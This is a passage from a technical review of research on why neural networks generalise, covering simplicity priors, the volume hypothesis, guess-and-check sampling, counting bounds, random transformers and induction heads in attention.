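### Ordered and chaotic networks

A prior that favours simple functions could exist without being the reason that trained networks generalise. Testing this requires changing the prior and seeing whether generalisation changes with it. ReLU networks are unsuitable because multiplying all their weights by the same positive number mostly just rescales the output, which doesn't change a yes-or-no answer. Mingard, Rees and colleagues therefore used tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out for large inputs, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the published version of the 2023 study.

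In deep tanh networks, the preference for simple functions weakens as the spread of the starting weights, σ, grows. When σ is small, the network is in an ordered regime, where successive layers bring similar inputs closer together. A large σ puts it in a chaotic regime, where the layers move similar inputs further apart, so flipping a single input bit can change the output almost unpredictably.

Mingard and colleagues trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training examples, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than guessing. Networks with σ = 1 generalised much better than those with σ = 8 when the target was simple, but both did badly when it was complex. In a similar test with 100 training examples, the σ = 1 networks found no solutions with a complexity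 above about 70, and the σ = 8 networks found none below it.

Even with σ = 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This bias was still too weak because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each of them has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found nearly this flat distribution at σ = 1. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.9K), the total for each level grows as 2^(0.1K), and functions of complexity 120 are together about 1,000 times as probable as those of complexity 20. In a thesis, Mingard argues more generally that a prior flatter than Zipf's law guarantees some error on new data, while a steeper one makes many functions too hard to fit.

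Mingard and colleagues also used the prior to predict the outcome of training. Let ε(f) be the fraction of all inputs on which f gives the wrong answer. The chance that f fits m randomly chosen training examples is about (1 − ε(f))^m, so Bayes' rule gives, averaged over training sets S,

P(f | S) ≈ P(f) × (1 − ε(f))^m / P(S)

where P(S) is the probability that random weights fit the examples. A function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs fits 64 examples only about once in 850 tries. The researchers grouped functions by complexity, approximated the second factor with the five most accurate functions at each level, and multiplied it by the measured prior. For three targets and several sizes of training set, the result closely followed the complexities of the functions that a variant of SGD actually found.

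This prediction involves no training, yet it shows the same difference between the two settings. This helps to rule out another possible explanation of the σ = 8 results, that large starting weights made the training process itself work badly. However, the prediction is only about levels of complexity, not individual functions. The 1,000 runs on a given target reached many different functions.

Increasing σ or the number of layers also worsened generalisation on small samples of handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). Corrupting some of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, narrowed the gap between the settings. On these datasets, Mingard and colleagues could measure the prior only roughly and couldn't calculate the prediction. They address why networks generalise at all. They treat why some networks generalise better than others as a separate question, and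 expect SGD's own biases to be part of the answer.

Mingard and colleagues describe the prior as determined by the architecture, but σ is a property of the initialisation, which the first section includes under the learning rule. In tanh networks, the prior therefore depends on both the architecture and the initialisation. In ReLU networks, σ has little effect on the prior, which depends mostly on the architecture.

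### Components that set the preference

To find out which parts of the architecture are responsible for these preferences, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, gave many architectures random weights and plotted each network's output over a square of inputs as a greyscale picture. They scored the pictures by how quickly the output varied, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compressed. The three scores largely agreed.

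| Component | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activations | Low complexity; with ReLU, at any depth and weight size |
| Tanh, sine and Gaussian activations | Complexity rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Low complexity, because values can bypass the nonlinear steps |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a fixed spread | Removes the effect of weight size |
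| Multiplying internal values together, as attention does | Higher complexity |
| Width | None |

Untrained transformers behaved similarly. An untrained GPT-2, an early language model, generated fairly repetitive sequences. They were more repetitive when the activation, the nonlinear step that follows each neuron's sum, was ReLU, and less repetitive when it was tanh or sine.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies, which adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies and adjusts only their strengths and offsets. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but the researchers call it practically useless because it lacks bias. Gradient descent therefore doesn't make every architecture favour simple functions strongly enough. In another test, they took an architecture that favours simple functions and started training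 from weights that computed a complex one. Training didn't end at a complex solution, which suggests that the architecture matters beyond its effect on the starting function.

A preference for low-complexity functions is harmful when the target is complex. Teney and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a sum of integers modulo M falls in the lower part of the range. A ReLU network succeeded for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, where the answer alternates faster, it fitted the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions after the researchers tuned the size of the activation's inputs. Others never did, so matching the target's complexity is not enough. The ReLU networks of the previous section could learn modular addition, probably because they received each number as a separate symbol with its own weights rather than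 as a magnitude.

In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned the activation function from data. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation, and an outer loop adjusted the activation's shape, described by about 50 points, to improve accuracy on held-out examples. For image classification, a search starting from ReLU produced a smooth variant that practitioners already use, with little gain in accuracy. Across 16 tabular datasets, where ordinary networks usually lose to decision trees, the learned activations closed the gap. For addition modulo 27, the search produced a wave-like activation, and networks using it learned about ten times faster than networks using ReLU.

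In these experiments the architecture depends on the data, because the search puts information about the task into the activation function. But they still show how much a single component can change what a network learns. One test used images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, each of which predicted the label. The ReLU network relied entirely on the digit and scored at chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation function tuned for photographs made the network rely more on the photograph, although with long enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digit.

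### Favoured directions

Architectures also differ in the directions of the input space in which they can easily detect a pattern. Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, placed two classes of points on concentric circles in a plane within a high-dimensional space, with only noise in the remaining dimensions. An MLP learned to separate the circles however the plane was oriented. ResNet18, a much larger image network with convolutions and residual connections, seldom generalised when the orientation was random, because it fitted the training points using noise in other directions.

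The explanation of Movahedi and colleagues starts from the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input affects the output most. They average over random weights and inputs:

G = average of (∇ₓf)(∇ₓf)ᵀ

For an MLP, G is proportional to the identity matrix, so all directions have equal weight, whereas for a ResNet a few directions dominate. A proof for simple cases shows that, at the start of training, the network's sensitivity changes in proportion to GSG, where S describes how the training data vary. Sensitivity along a direction with almost no weight in G therefore changes very little, even if the data vary strongly along it. The same is conjectured to hold for other architectures and the rest of training. Experiments on small image networks and transformers support this, though most omitted normalisation layers.

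Simplicity alone cannot fully predict which function a network will learn. Movahedi and colleagues built data that a network could classify either by a straight line along one direction or by a circle in two favoured directions. When the straight-line feature also lay in a favoured direction, the networks used it. As the researchers moved it to less favoured directions, the networks with structured geometry came to rely on the circle, even though it is the more complex rule. Rotating the data can therefore be enough to make the same function easy or hard for a given architecture.

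### Why a preferred function doesn't identify an algorithm

The prior probability of a function counts every set of weights that computes it, whatever the steps. If each set of weights implements one algorithm A, the probability of a function is a sum:

P(f) = P(f computed by A₁) + P(f computed by A₂) + …

Measuring P(f) doesn't reveal the individual terms. The lookup table and the running count for parity compute the same function, so they have the same Lempel-Ziv complexity and the same P(f). This is also true of the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition. A preference for simple functions can make a network more likely to continue the parity or addition pattern, but it gives no reason to expect one algorithm over the other.

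The counting argument may also apply to algorithms. An algorithm that works for many settings of the weights should turn up more often in random networks than one that works for only a few. Testing this would require sorting random networks by their internal steps, but networks that solve large tasks are too rare to find by plain sampling. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) notes that networks that fit the training data are easier to find when the target is simple. The next section covers samples of networks that fit the training data.

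### Transformers with random inner layers

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, tested in another way whether random weights already contain a useful algorithm. They left the inner weights of two-layer transformers, including attention, at their random starting values. They trained only the embeddings, which turn input symbols and positions into lists of numbers, and the output layer, which turns the final numbers into scores. The four tasks were addition modulo 199, finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in a sequence, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether parentheses balance.

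| Test accuracy | Random inner layers, width 1,024 | Random inner layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding a value | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

A fully trained LSTM, an older architecture that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, reached only 53% on ten-digit addition. Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random layers can already perform these tasks and that training only has to find the right encoding.

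Part of the solution may lie in the trained encoding rather than in the random layers. For modular addition, the input embeddings alone contain about 200,000 trained numbers, enough to hold a good part of the solution. The parentheses task is better evidence for the random layers. It has only four symbols, and the network still reached 100% accuracy when the position embeddings were also left random, which left only about 8,000 numbers to train. Training both the input embeddings and the output layer mattered for modular addition, where training the output layer alone gave 0.4% accuracy on new pairs.

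Random transformers did poorly on tasks that need many independent pieces of information. A random transformer of width 128 got 4.5% right when trained to memorise random associations between numbers, compared with 80.5% for a fully trained one. It also stored less per trained weight, 0.41 bits against 2.88, so having fewer trainable weights doesn't fully explain the difference. On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 predicted the next word about as well as a fully trained one of width 32, and its text was mostly grammatical but made little sense. When Zhong and Andreas trained random transformers to imitate other small transformers, the error rose sharply as the width of the imitated network increased from 12 to 32.

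One explanation for both the successes and the failures is the number of dimensions a task needs. In the modular addition network, ten directions accounted for 64% of the variation after the first random layer, compared with 21% in a fully trained network. The embeddings apparently confine the computation to a small subspace where the random layers happen to do something useful. A wide network has more such subspaces, but a task that needs many dimensions at once doesn't fit into any of them.

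The modular addition network had also arranged its numbers in circles, and Zhong and Andreas describe its solution as clock-like, though the measurements are less clear. The right answer's score depended little on the difference between the two inputs, which is typical of the clock. But on the measure that compares the scores' sensitivity to the two embeddings, the network scored 0.88, close to the 1 expected of a network that simply adds the embeddings, as the pizza does. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training gradually refines the mechanisms available in the random layers or builds different ones.

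## Networks that fit the data without gradient descent

If trained networks do well on new inputs because their architecture favours certain functions, then networks that fit the training examples without gradient descent should also do well. Researchers can test this with a procedure called guess-and-check, in which they draw random weights, discard every network that makes a mistake on the training examples, and measure the test accuracy of the rest. The remaining networks have the same architecture as trained ones and fit the same examples, so a difference in test accuracy must come from how SGD chooses among the weights that fit.

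### The volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis holds that most of the weights that fit the training data also generalise well. In symbols, for randomly drawn weights θ and some small error ε,

P(test error of θ ≤ ε | θ fits the training set) ≈ 1

If the draws are uniform within a box, this probability is a share of volume, hence the name. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, proposed the hypothesis and also claimed that SGD generalises because it is more likely to land in the larger region. The hypothesis could be true even if the claim about SGD is false, since most fitting weights might generalise fairly well while SGD still finds rarer ones that do better.

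*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that many small regions of good solutions can add up to a large share, so the good solutions don't have to form one large region. The hypothesis also doesn't predict how the absolute volume of a solution changes as the dataset grows.

### The counting argument

Suppose the target function has a prior probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Guess-and-check then needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 draws on average to hit the target, which fits any training set. It may stop sooner, at another function that also fits. Either way it chooses among roughly a million candidates at most, and the only danger is that an inaccurate one fits by luck. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 140 random examples with probability 0.9¹⁴⁰, or about one in 2.5 million. Even if all million candidates were this inaccurate, we would expect fewer than one of them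 to fit. For a prior probability p and an error ε, the number of examples needed is roughly

n ≈ ln(1/p) / ε

which gives ln(2²⁰)/0.1 ≈ 139 here.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, made this argument rigorous. They proved that the chosen network has an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples exceeds

(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

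The extra term raises the requirement in the example to about 250 training examples for 95% confidence. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge network needs no more data than a small one if both give the target the same prior probability. Among weight settings that fit the training data, the share with an error above ε also falls exponentially as examples are added. With 1,000 examples, that share is roughly one in a million for all but a similarly small share of training sets.

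The argument gives only a weak guarantee when there are few examples. Rearranged, it limits the error to about ln(1/p)/n, which for 30 examples is 46%, hardly better than guessing at random between two classes. It also doesn't compare random networks with trained ones, which could be more accurate still.

The target's prior probability is the quantity that matters in this argument, so *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, by Ari Pakman, Lior Kreimer and Yakir Berchenko, treats the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of the preference for simple functions rather than a rival explanation. Whether a region of weights generalises well depends on the target, because the same weights can be right about one target and wrong about another with the same training labels.

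### Early evidence for the hypothesis

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* trained one image network with 11 gradient-based methods and two that use no gradients, and every version generalised far better than a linear model. This was an early hint that the methods benefited from something they had in common.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared trained and random networks function by function. Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits using 10,000 training images. They identified each function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰ functions, or about 10³⁰. They then estimated two probabilities for a function f and a training set S:

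P_SGD(f | S): SGD, started from random weights, ends at f

P_B(f | S): random weights compute f, given that they fit S

For the first, they trained the network a million times, stopping each run once it made no training errors. They couldn't measure the second by sampling random weights, because these practically never fit 10,000 images. Instead they used the fact that as a random network gets wider, its outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint bell-curve distribution called a Gaussian process. A computer can condition this distribution on the training labels directly and draw samples from the result.

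The two sets of probabilities were close. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the total in both cases. Their two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average fitting function had a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. The average test error was 1.61% for the random samples and 1.88% for SGD. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other optimisers, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and with an LSTM on film reviews. They concluded that SGD behaves to a first approximation like a Bayesian sampler, which picks among the functions that fit the data in proportion to their prior probability. On this view, optimiser settings such as batch size have only second-order effects.

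This is substantial evidence, since it covers thousands of training examples, but the Gaussian process treats the random networks as infinitely wide, and real networks may behave differently.

Chiang and colleagues ran guess-and-check on LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept the networks that fitted the training set, which contained 2 to 32 images from two classes. These networks had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD, even though LeNet can fit such a training set and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. A search that changes one weight at a time, also without gradients, gave similar results on somewhat larger training sets.

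However, Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training losses, after rescaling the weights so that a network couldn't lower its loss just by enlarging its outputs. In slides about the work, they acknowledge that SGD would otherwise do much better, because most random networks that fit the data have a higher loss. The volume hypothesis is about all the weights that fit the data, but the comparison covers only an untypical, low-loss part of them.

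### SGD from better starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced much of the agreement to poor training. Weights between −1 and 1 are large for this network, so its outputs are large too. Once the network labels the training images correctly, these large outputs make the loss and its gradient tiny, and SGD nearly stops even if some training images are still close to the boundary between the two classes.

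On 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD started this way reached a test accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for guess-and-check. When Peleg and Hein used a standard initialisation, which scales each layer's weights to its size, SGD reached 96.3%. The change didn't improve guess-and-check, since rescaling a ReLU layer doesn't affect the predicted labels.

They also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check. Although these networks already fitted all the training images, further training improved the test accuracy of almost every one. In this setting, weights that generalise as well as SGD's must therefore take up only a small part of the volume of weights that fit the training images.

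Peleg and Hein also varied the network's size to separate the effects of architecture and SGD. Widening LeNet improved the networks found by SGD but left those found by guess-and-check about the same, so they attributed the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse, and made SGD worse or left it unchanged, so they attributed that harm to the architecture. Chiang and colleagues had reported that random networks improve with width, but that result depended on how they rescaled the loss. Peleg and Hein made the same kind of comparison with a different rescaling, based on how sensitive the output is to the input, and found the opposite trend. They based their main conclusions on the average accuracy over all fitting networks, which doesn't depend on the choice of rescaling.

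Their evidence is strong for very small training sets, but guess-and-check can't be used on much larger ones. Random guessing labels 32 examples correctly about once in 4.3 billion tries with two classes, and once in 10³² tries with ten.

### Weights as molecules

To study larger training sets, researchers need to estimate volumes without relying on random draws of weights that happen to fit the data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, borrowed a method from physics, treating the weights as positions of atoms and the training loss as energy. The logarithm of the volume of weights with a given loss and test performance then corresponds to entropy, which molecular simulations can estimate.

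They applied this to points on two spirals, house prices, handwritten digits, photographs and the properties of polymers. The training sets ranged from 40 spiral points to 2,500 photographs. At low training loss, the typical test performance across the available volume was at least as good as SGD's at the same loss, and usually better. On the spirals, random sampling would have beaten SGD by a large margin. This is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found.

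However, on a regression version of the spiral task with 250 training points, the advantage shrank as the researchers widened the hidden layers from 30 neurons, and it disappeared at 1,000. They used the Adam optimiser for that comparison because SGD did much worse. Researchers have since used the same method to find a more pronounced advantage in networks that show grokking, the delayed rise in test accuracy. According to *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, gradient-based optimisers can lower the loss so quickly in these networks that the weights get stuck where they fit the training data but don't generalise.

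### Counting binary networks

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the conflicting results came from the size of the training set, and measured how the comparison changes between 30 and 600 examples. They used networks in which every weight is either 1 or −1. A network with N such weights has 2^N possible settings, so volume can be measured by counting settings. The smallest of their three networks, the base model, has 75,958 weights, with one convolutional layer followed by two fully connected layers. One of the other networks adds a second convolutional layer, and the other doubles the width of the hidden layer.

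Let g(A, Q) be the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Checking every network is impossible, but the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed in 2001, can estimate the relative sizes of these numbers. It starts with the same estimate for every pair of accuracies and wanders from network to network. At each step, the program flips a few weights, typically between three and nine, and measures the accuracies of the new network. It accepts the change with probability

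min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′))

where A′ and Q′ are the new accuracies. If the estimate for the new pair is 1,000 times that for the old one, the program accepts the move once in 1,000 tries. It always accepts a move in the other direction.

After every step, the program multiplies the estimate for its current pair by a factor f, which starts at about 2.72. Pairs with many networks come up often at first, so their estimates grow and the program becomes less likely to move to them. Eventually all pairs come up about equally often, so the estimates must be roughly proportional to the true counts, because they offset the differences between those counts. The program then replaces f with its square root, which makes the corrections finer, and repeats the process until f is almost exactly 1.

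Pakman and colleagues ran several of these walks in parallel over overlapping ranges of test accuracy and let neighbouring walks exchange networks. The slowest case took 645 hours and almost a billion steps per walk. Among networks with no training errors, the counts peaked sharply at one test accuracy, so a network chosen at random from these would almost certainly have an accuracy near that peak. The table compares the peak with the test accuracy reached by gradient descent for the base model. Guessing would give 10%, since there are ten classes. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.

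| Dataset and training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Gradient descent in this table uses all the training examples at every step. The researchers also tried SGD with small batches, which was usually somewhat less accurate. The gap was smaller with 600 examples than with 30 for all three networks, on both datasets and with both training methods, but it didn't always shrink steadily. Between 300 and 600 examples, it grew for the network with the extra layer on MNIST, and on Fashion-MNIST it grew relative to SGD for the base model and the network with the extra layer. These increases were at most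 4.3 points, and the accuracies used to calculate them had reported uncertainties of 2.5 to 6.6 points.

The gap in percentage points shrinks partly because both methods are getting closer to 100% accuracy. On MNIST, random sampling with the base model made 1.7 times as many test errors as gradient descent when both had 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many when both had 600, so by this measure the advantage of gradient descent grew. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, so the gap narrowed by both measures.

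The gap also never fell below 5.4 points, and 600 examples are only 1% of the standard MNIST training set. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture's influence grows with more data. This pattern fits both the counting argument, in which random networks become accurate once the examples outnumber ln(1/p)/ε, and the close agreement that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 images. Pakman and colleagues acknowledge, however, that binary networks of this size are very different from the networks in use.

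The size of the training set can't be the whole explanation. Random sampling beat SGD on Yang and colleagues' spiral task, which had only 40 training points, close to the 32 images that Peleg and Hein used. Yang and colleagues' networks also had far fewer weights per training example. Their network for handwritten digits had 362 weights for 250 images, while the base binary model had 75,958 weights for 300. Since random sampling's advantage faded as networks got wider, the number of weights per example probably matters as well. The quality of training probably matters too, because a better initialisation alone improved SGD's result by almost 13 points in Peleg and Hein's experiment.

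### Small networks inside large ones

The counting argument works only if the target function has a reasonably high prior probability. Buzaglo and colleagues showed how this can happen when a small network, the teacher, computes the target exactly. A larger network can contain a copy of the teacher, with the remaining neurons switched off. The weights leading into those neurons can then take any value, so an enormous number of large networks compute the same function.

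For example, the teacher might have ten inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, and the large network 100 hidden neurons. Each weight has 16 possible values, including zero, and there are no biases. Three neurons of the large network copy the teacher, which fixes 30 incoming and three outgoing weights. The other 97 neurons need an outgoing weight of zero, but their 970 incoming weights can take any value. The copy therefore fixes 130 of the 1,100 weights, so the target's prior probability is at least 16⁻¹³⁰. The counting argument then gives about 130 × ln 16 / 0.1 ≈ 3,600 examples for 10% error. Counting all 1,100 weights would give about 30,500.

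With more layers, switching off a neuron usually requires setting more parameters to zero, because the neuron may connect to several copied neurons in the next layer. If each neuron has its own scaling factor, as in many practical networks, setting that one factor to zero is enough, and the bound improves.

Weights that vary continuously pose a problem for this proof, since a random weight then has no chance of being exactly zero or of matching the teacher exactly. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solved it by giving every weight in the copy a small range in which the function hardly changes. For a small ReLU network of width w and depth d inside a large one of width W and depth D, the error on new inputs is, with high probability, at most of the order of

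w d W D / n

where n is the number of examples. This leaves out logarithmic factors and a dependence on the numbers of inputs and outputs. If w = 5, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 100,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. The factor d is there because small changes to the weights can build up from layer to layer, so a deeper teacher leaves less room for each weight.

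The theorem assumes that the training labels are noiseless and that the small network approximates the target to within half a chosen tolerance on every possible input. The random weights are uniform within fixed limits and must fit every training label to within the full tolerance. A prediction counts as an error if it misses by more than the tolerance. Madhow and Wang also allow m corrupted labels, which changes the numerator to W(wD + m)d. The bound is then useful only if the corrupted labels are a small share of the data, and that share must be smaller for wider networks.

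All of this depends on there being a small network that computes or closely approximates the target, and nobody has shown that one exists for tasks such as recognising photographs. The theorems also give only upper limits on the error of random networks, so gradient descent could still do better. It provably does in matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which the network is a product of matrices. As such a model gets wider, guess-and-check generalises worse and eventually does worse than gradient descent.

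The effect of size on random networks thus varies a good deal from one setting to another:

| Random networks that fit the data | Wider | Deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Image networks, at most 32 examples | About the same | Worse |
| Binary networks, 30 to 600 examples | Usually slightly better | Mixed |
| Matrix factorisation, by proof | Worse | Better |

These results give no general rule about width or depth, and a claim that an architecture has a helpful volume bias needs to specify the task and the amount of data.

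### Volumes around a trained network

Random sampling is not a feasible way to find a working language model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated a chance of one in 10 to the power of 360 million that random starting weights would behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. Other weights might work as well as Pythia's while behaving differently, so the chance of drawing some good model is higher, but still too low for anyone to find one by guessing.

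Scherlis and Belrose instead measured the volume around networks that training had found. They moved away from the trained weights in many random directions and recorded how far they could go before the network's predictions changed by more than a set amount. These distances give an estimate of the volume, but a plain average underestimates it by millions of orders of magnitude because it misses the rare directions in which the weights can move furthest. Sampling those directions more often corrected much of this error. Overfitted networks had smaller volumes around them than networks that generalised well, as the volume hypothesis would suggest. This supports the hypothesis only indirectly, since many small regions could still have more total volume than a few large ones.

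They defend a weaker version of the claim that training samples in proportion to volume, in which the chance of ending up in one low-loss region rather than another is proportional to the prior probability of its surroundings. They think SGD violates the exact version within a single region, where some directions are much steeper than others.

### The steps inside sampled networks

All these experiments compare networks by their outputs, mostly by test accuracy, and none examines the algorithms that produce those outputs. Mingard and colleagues, for example, treat two networks as the same if they give the same labels to 100 images, however they compute those labels. Even a gap in accuracy doesn't show that the algorithms differ, because a sampled network and a trained one might carry out the same steps with different precision.

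The embedding proofs come closest to a result about algorithms. A large network that contains an exact copy of a small one also runs the small one's algorithm, so the number of weight settings that contain a copy is a lower bound on the number that implement the algorithm. But a random network that fits the data need not contain such a copy. The proofs use the copies only to show that the target has enough prior probability. Similarly, Madhow and Wang's proof for corrupted labels adds a component that memorises the wrong labels, but they don't expect a typical random network to contain it.

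The Wang–Landau method could help because its random walk passes through networks that fit the training data. Researchers could save some of these networks, apply the swap test to their intermediate values, and check whether trained networks use the same algorithms in similar proportions.

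## What attention makes easy to learn

The sampling experiments compare networks only by their answers. Researchers studying attention, the central operation in the transformer, have also compared how networks reach those answers. They trained networks with and without attention on the same recall tasks, examined the steps each network used, and found several ways of reaching the same answer.

### A weighted average chosen by content

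A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers for each one. An attention head multiplies each list by three trained matrices, which give the position a query, a key and a value. To update position t, the head compares that position's query with the key at every position up to t, multiplying matching entries and adding the products. It then averages the values, with more weight on the positions whose keys match better:

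oₜ = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(qₜ · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ · kⱼ)

The exponentials keep every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. Researchers call this step the softmax. Suppose the query is (2, 0) and there are three positions.

| Position | Key | Value | Score q · k | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 10 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.867 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 20 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.016 |
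| 3 | (1, 1) | 30 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.117 |

The output is 0.867 × 10 + 0.016 × 20 + 0.117 × 30 = 12.5, which is close to the value at position 1. With the query (0, 2), the output is 21.0, close to the value at position 2. Doubling the original query to (4, 0) puts more weight on position 1 and brings the output to 10.4.

A head can therefore move information from one position to another, and the contents of the positions determine which one the information comes from. The head applies the same three matrices at every position. An MLP that takes the whole sequence as one concatenated input has separate weights for each position, so learning to match the third token with the eighth doesn't teach it to match the fourth with the ninth.

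### Induction heads

The best-understood use of attention is a circuit that copies from earlier in the text. After "A B … A", it raises the probability that B comes next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers do this:

1. At B, a previous-token head attends to the position just before it and adds a record of A to B's numbers.
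2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches positions with a record of A. The best match is B.
3. The induction head copies B's identity to the current position, which makes B a likelier prediction.

The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it works for pairs that never occurred in training. It takes two steps because a head scores a position using only that position's contents, and the contents of B's position don't include A until the previous-token head copies it there.

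Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 within a short window early in training. A difference of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window. The models' mistakes changed too. For example, on the opening of a Harry Potter book, they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

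Induction heads and in-context learning appear together during training, but they could have a common cause. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each position's key was mixed with the key of the position before it, in a learned proportion. This lets a single head match on the preceding token without help from another layer. With this change, one-layer transformers developed in-context learning, which they ordinarily hardly do, and deeper ones developed it earlier than usual. In small transformers made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues didn't remove heads from their largest models, and they described the evidence there as mainly correlational.

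Even with attention, induction heads take time to learn. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time before an induction head emerges in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length.

### Copying heads and task heads in larger models

Later experiments did remove heads from larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance after their induction heads were removed. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse without them but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

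The results differ for few-shot tasks, in which a prompt gives a few worked examples, such as words with their translations, and the model has to continue the pattern. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. Some heads have both properties, so the experiment removed heads of each type but kept those that also scored high on the measure for the other type. Across 19 tasks, few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads.

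This is compatible with the 2022 results because the two studies measured different things. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applied both measures to three models. Removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the prediction of later tokens.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) separated literal copying from other in-context learning during training. Its training method omits the loss on every token that an induction circuit could predict, so training doesn't reward copying. The models had fewer and weaker induction heads, but still learned few-shot tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt. Literal copying is therefore not a necessary step towards this kind of in-context learning.

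The heads involved may still be related to induction heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found heads that copy whole concepts spanning several tokens, alongside heads that copy single tokens. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that continue a pattern of abstract variables, and suggests that their output is a kind of function vector. So there is strong evidence that induction heads cause literal copying, but the claim that they produce most in-context learning in large models requires a much looser definition of an induction head.

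### Copying with a fixed-size memory

A transformer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory grows with the text. Recurrent networks read one token at a time and update a memory of fixed size. So do state-space models such as Mamba, and so does linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. In the example above, linear attention would multiply each key by its value and add up the results:

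10 × (2, 0) + 20 × (0, 2) + 30 × (1, 1) = (50, 70)

The whole memory is these two numbers, and any further pairs would go into them too. Multiplying by the query (2, 0) gives 2 × 50 = 100, or 16.7 after division by the total score of 6. The softmax came closer to the matching value of 10.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit for every network of this type. A memory of b bits has 2^b possible states, so after reading its input the network can produce at most 2^b different copies. With D possible tokens there are D^L strings of length L, and therefore

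P(correct copy of a random string) ≤ 2^b / D^L

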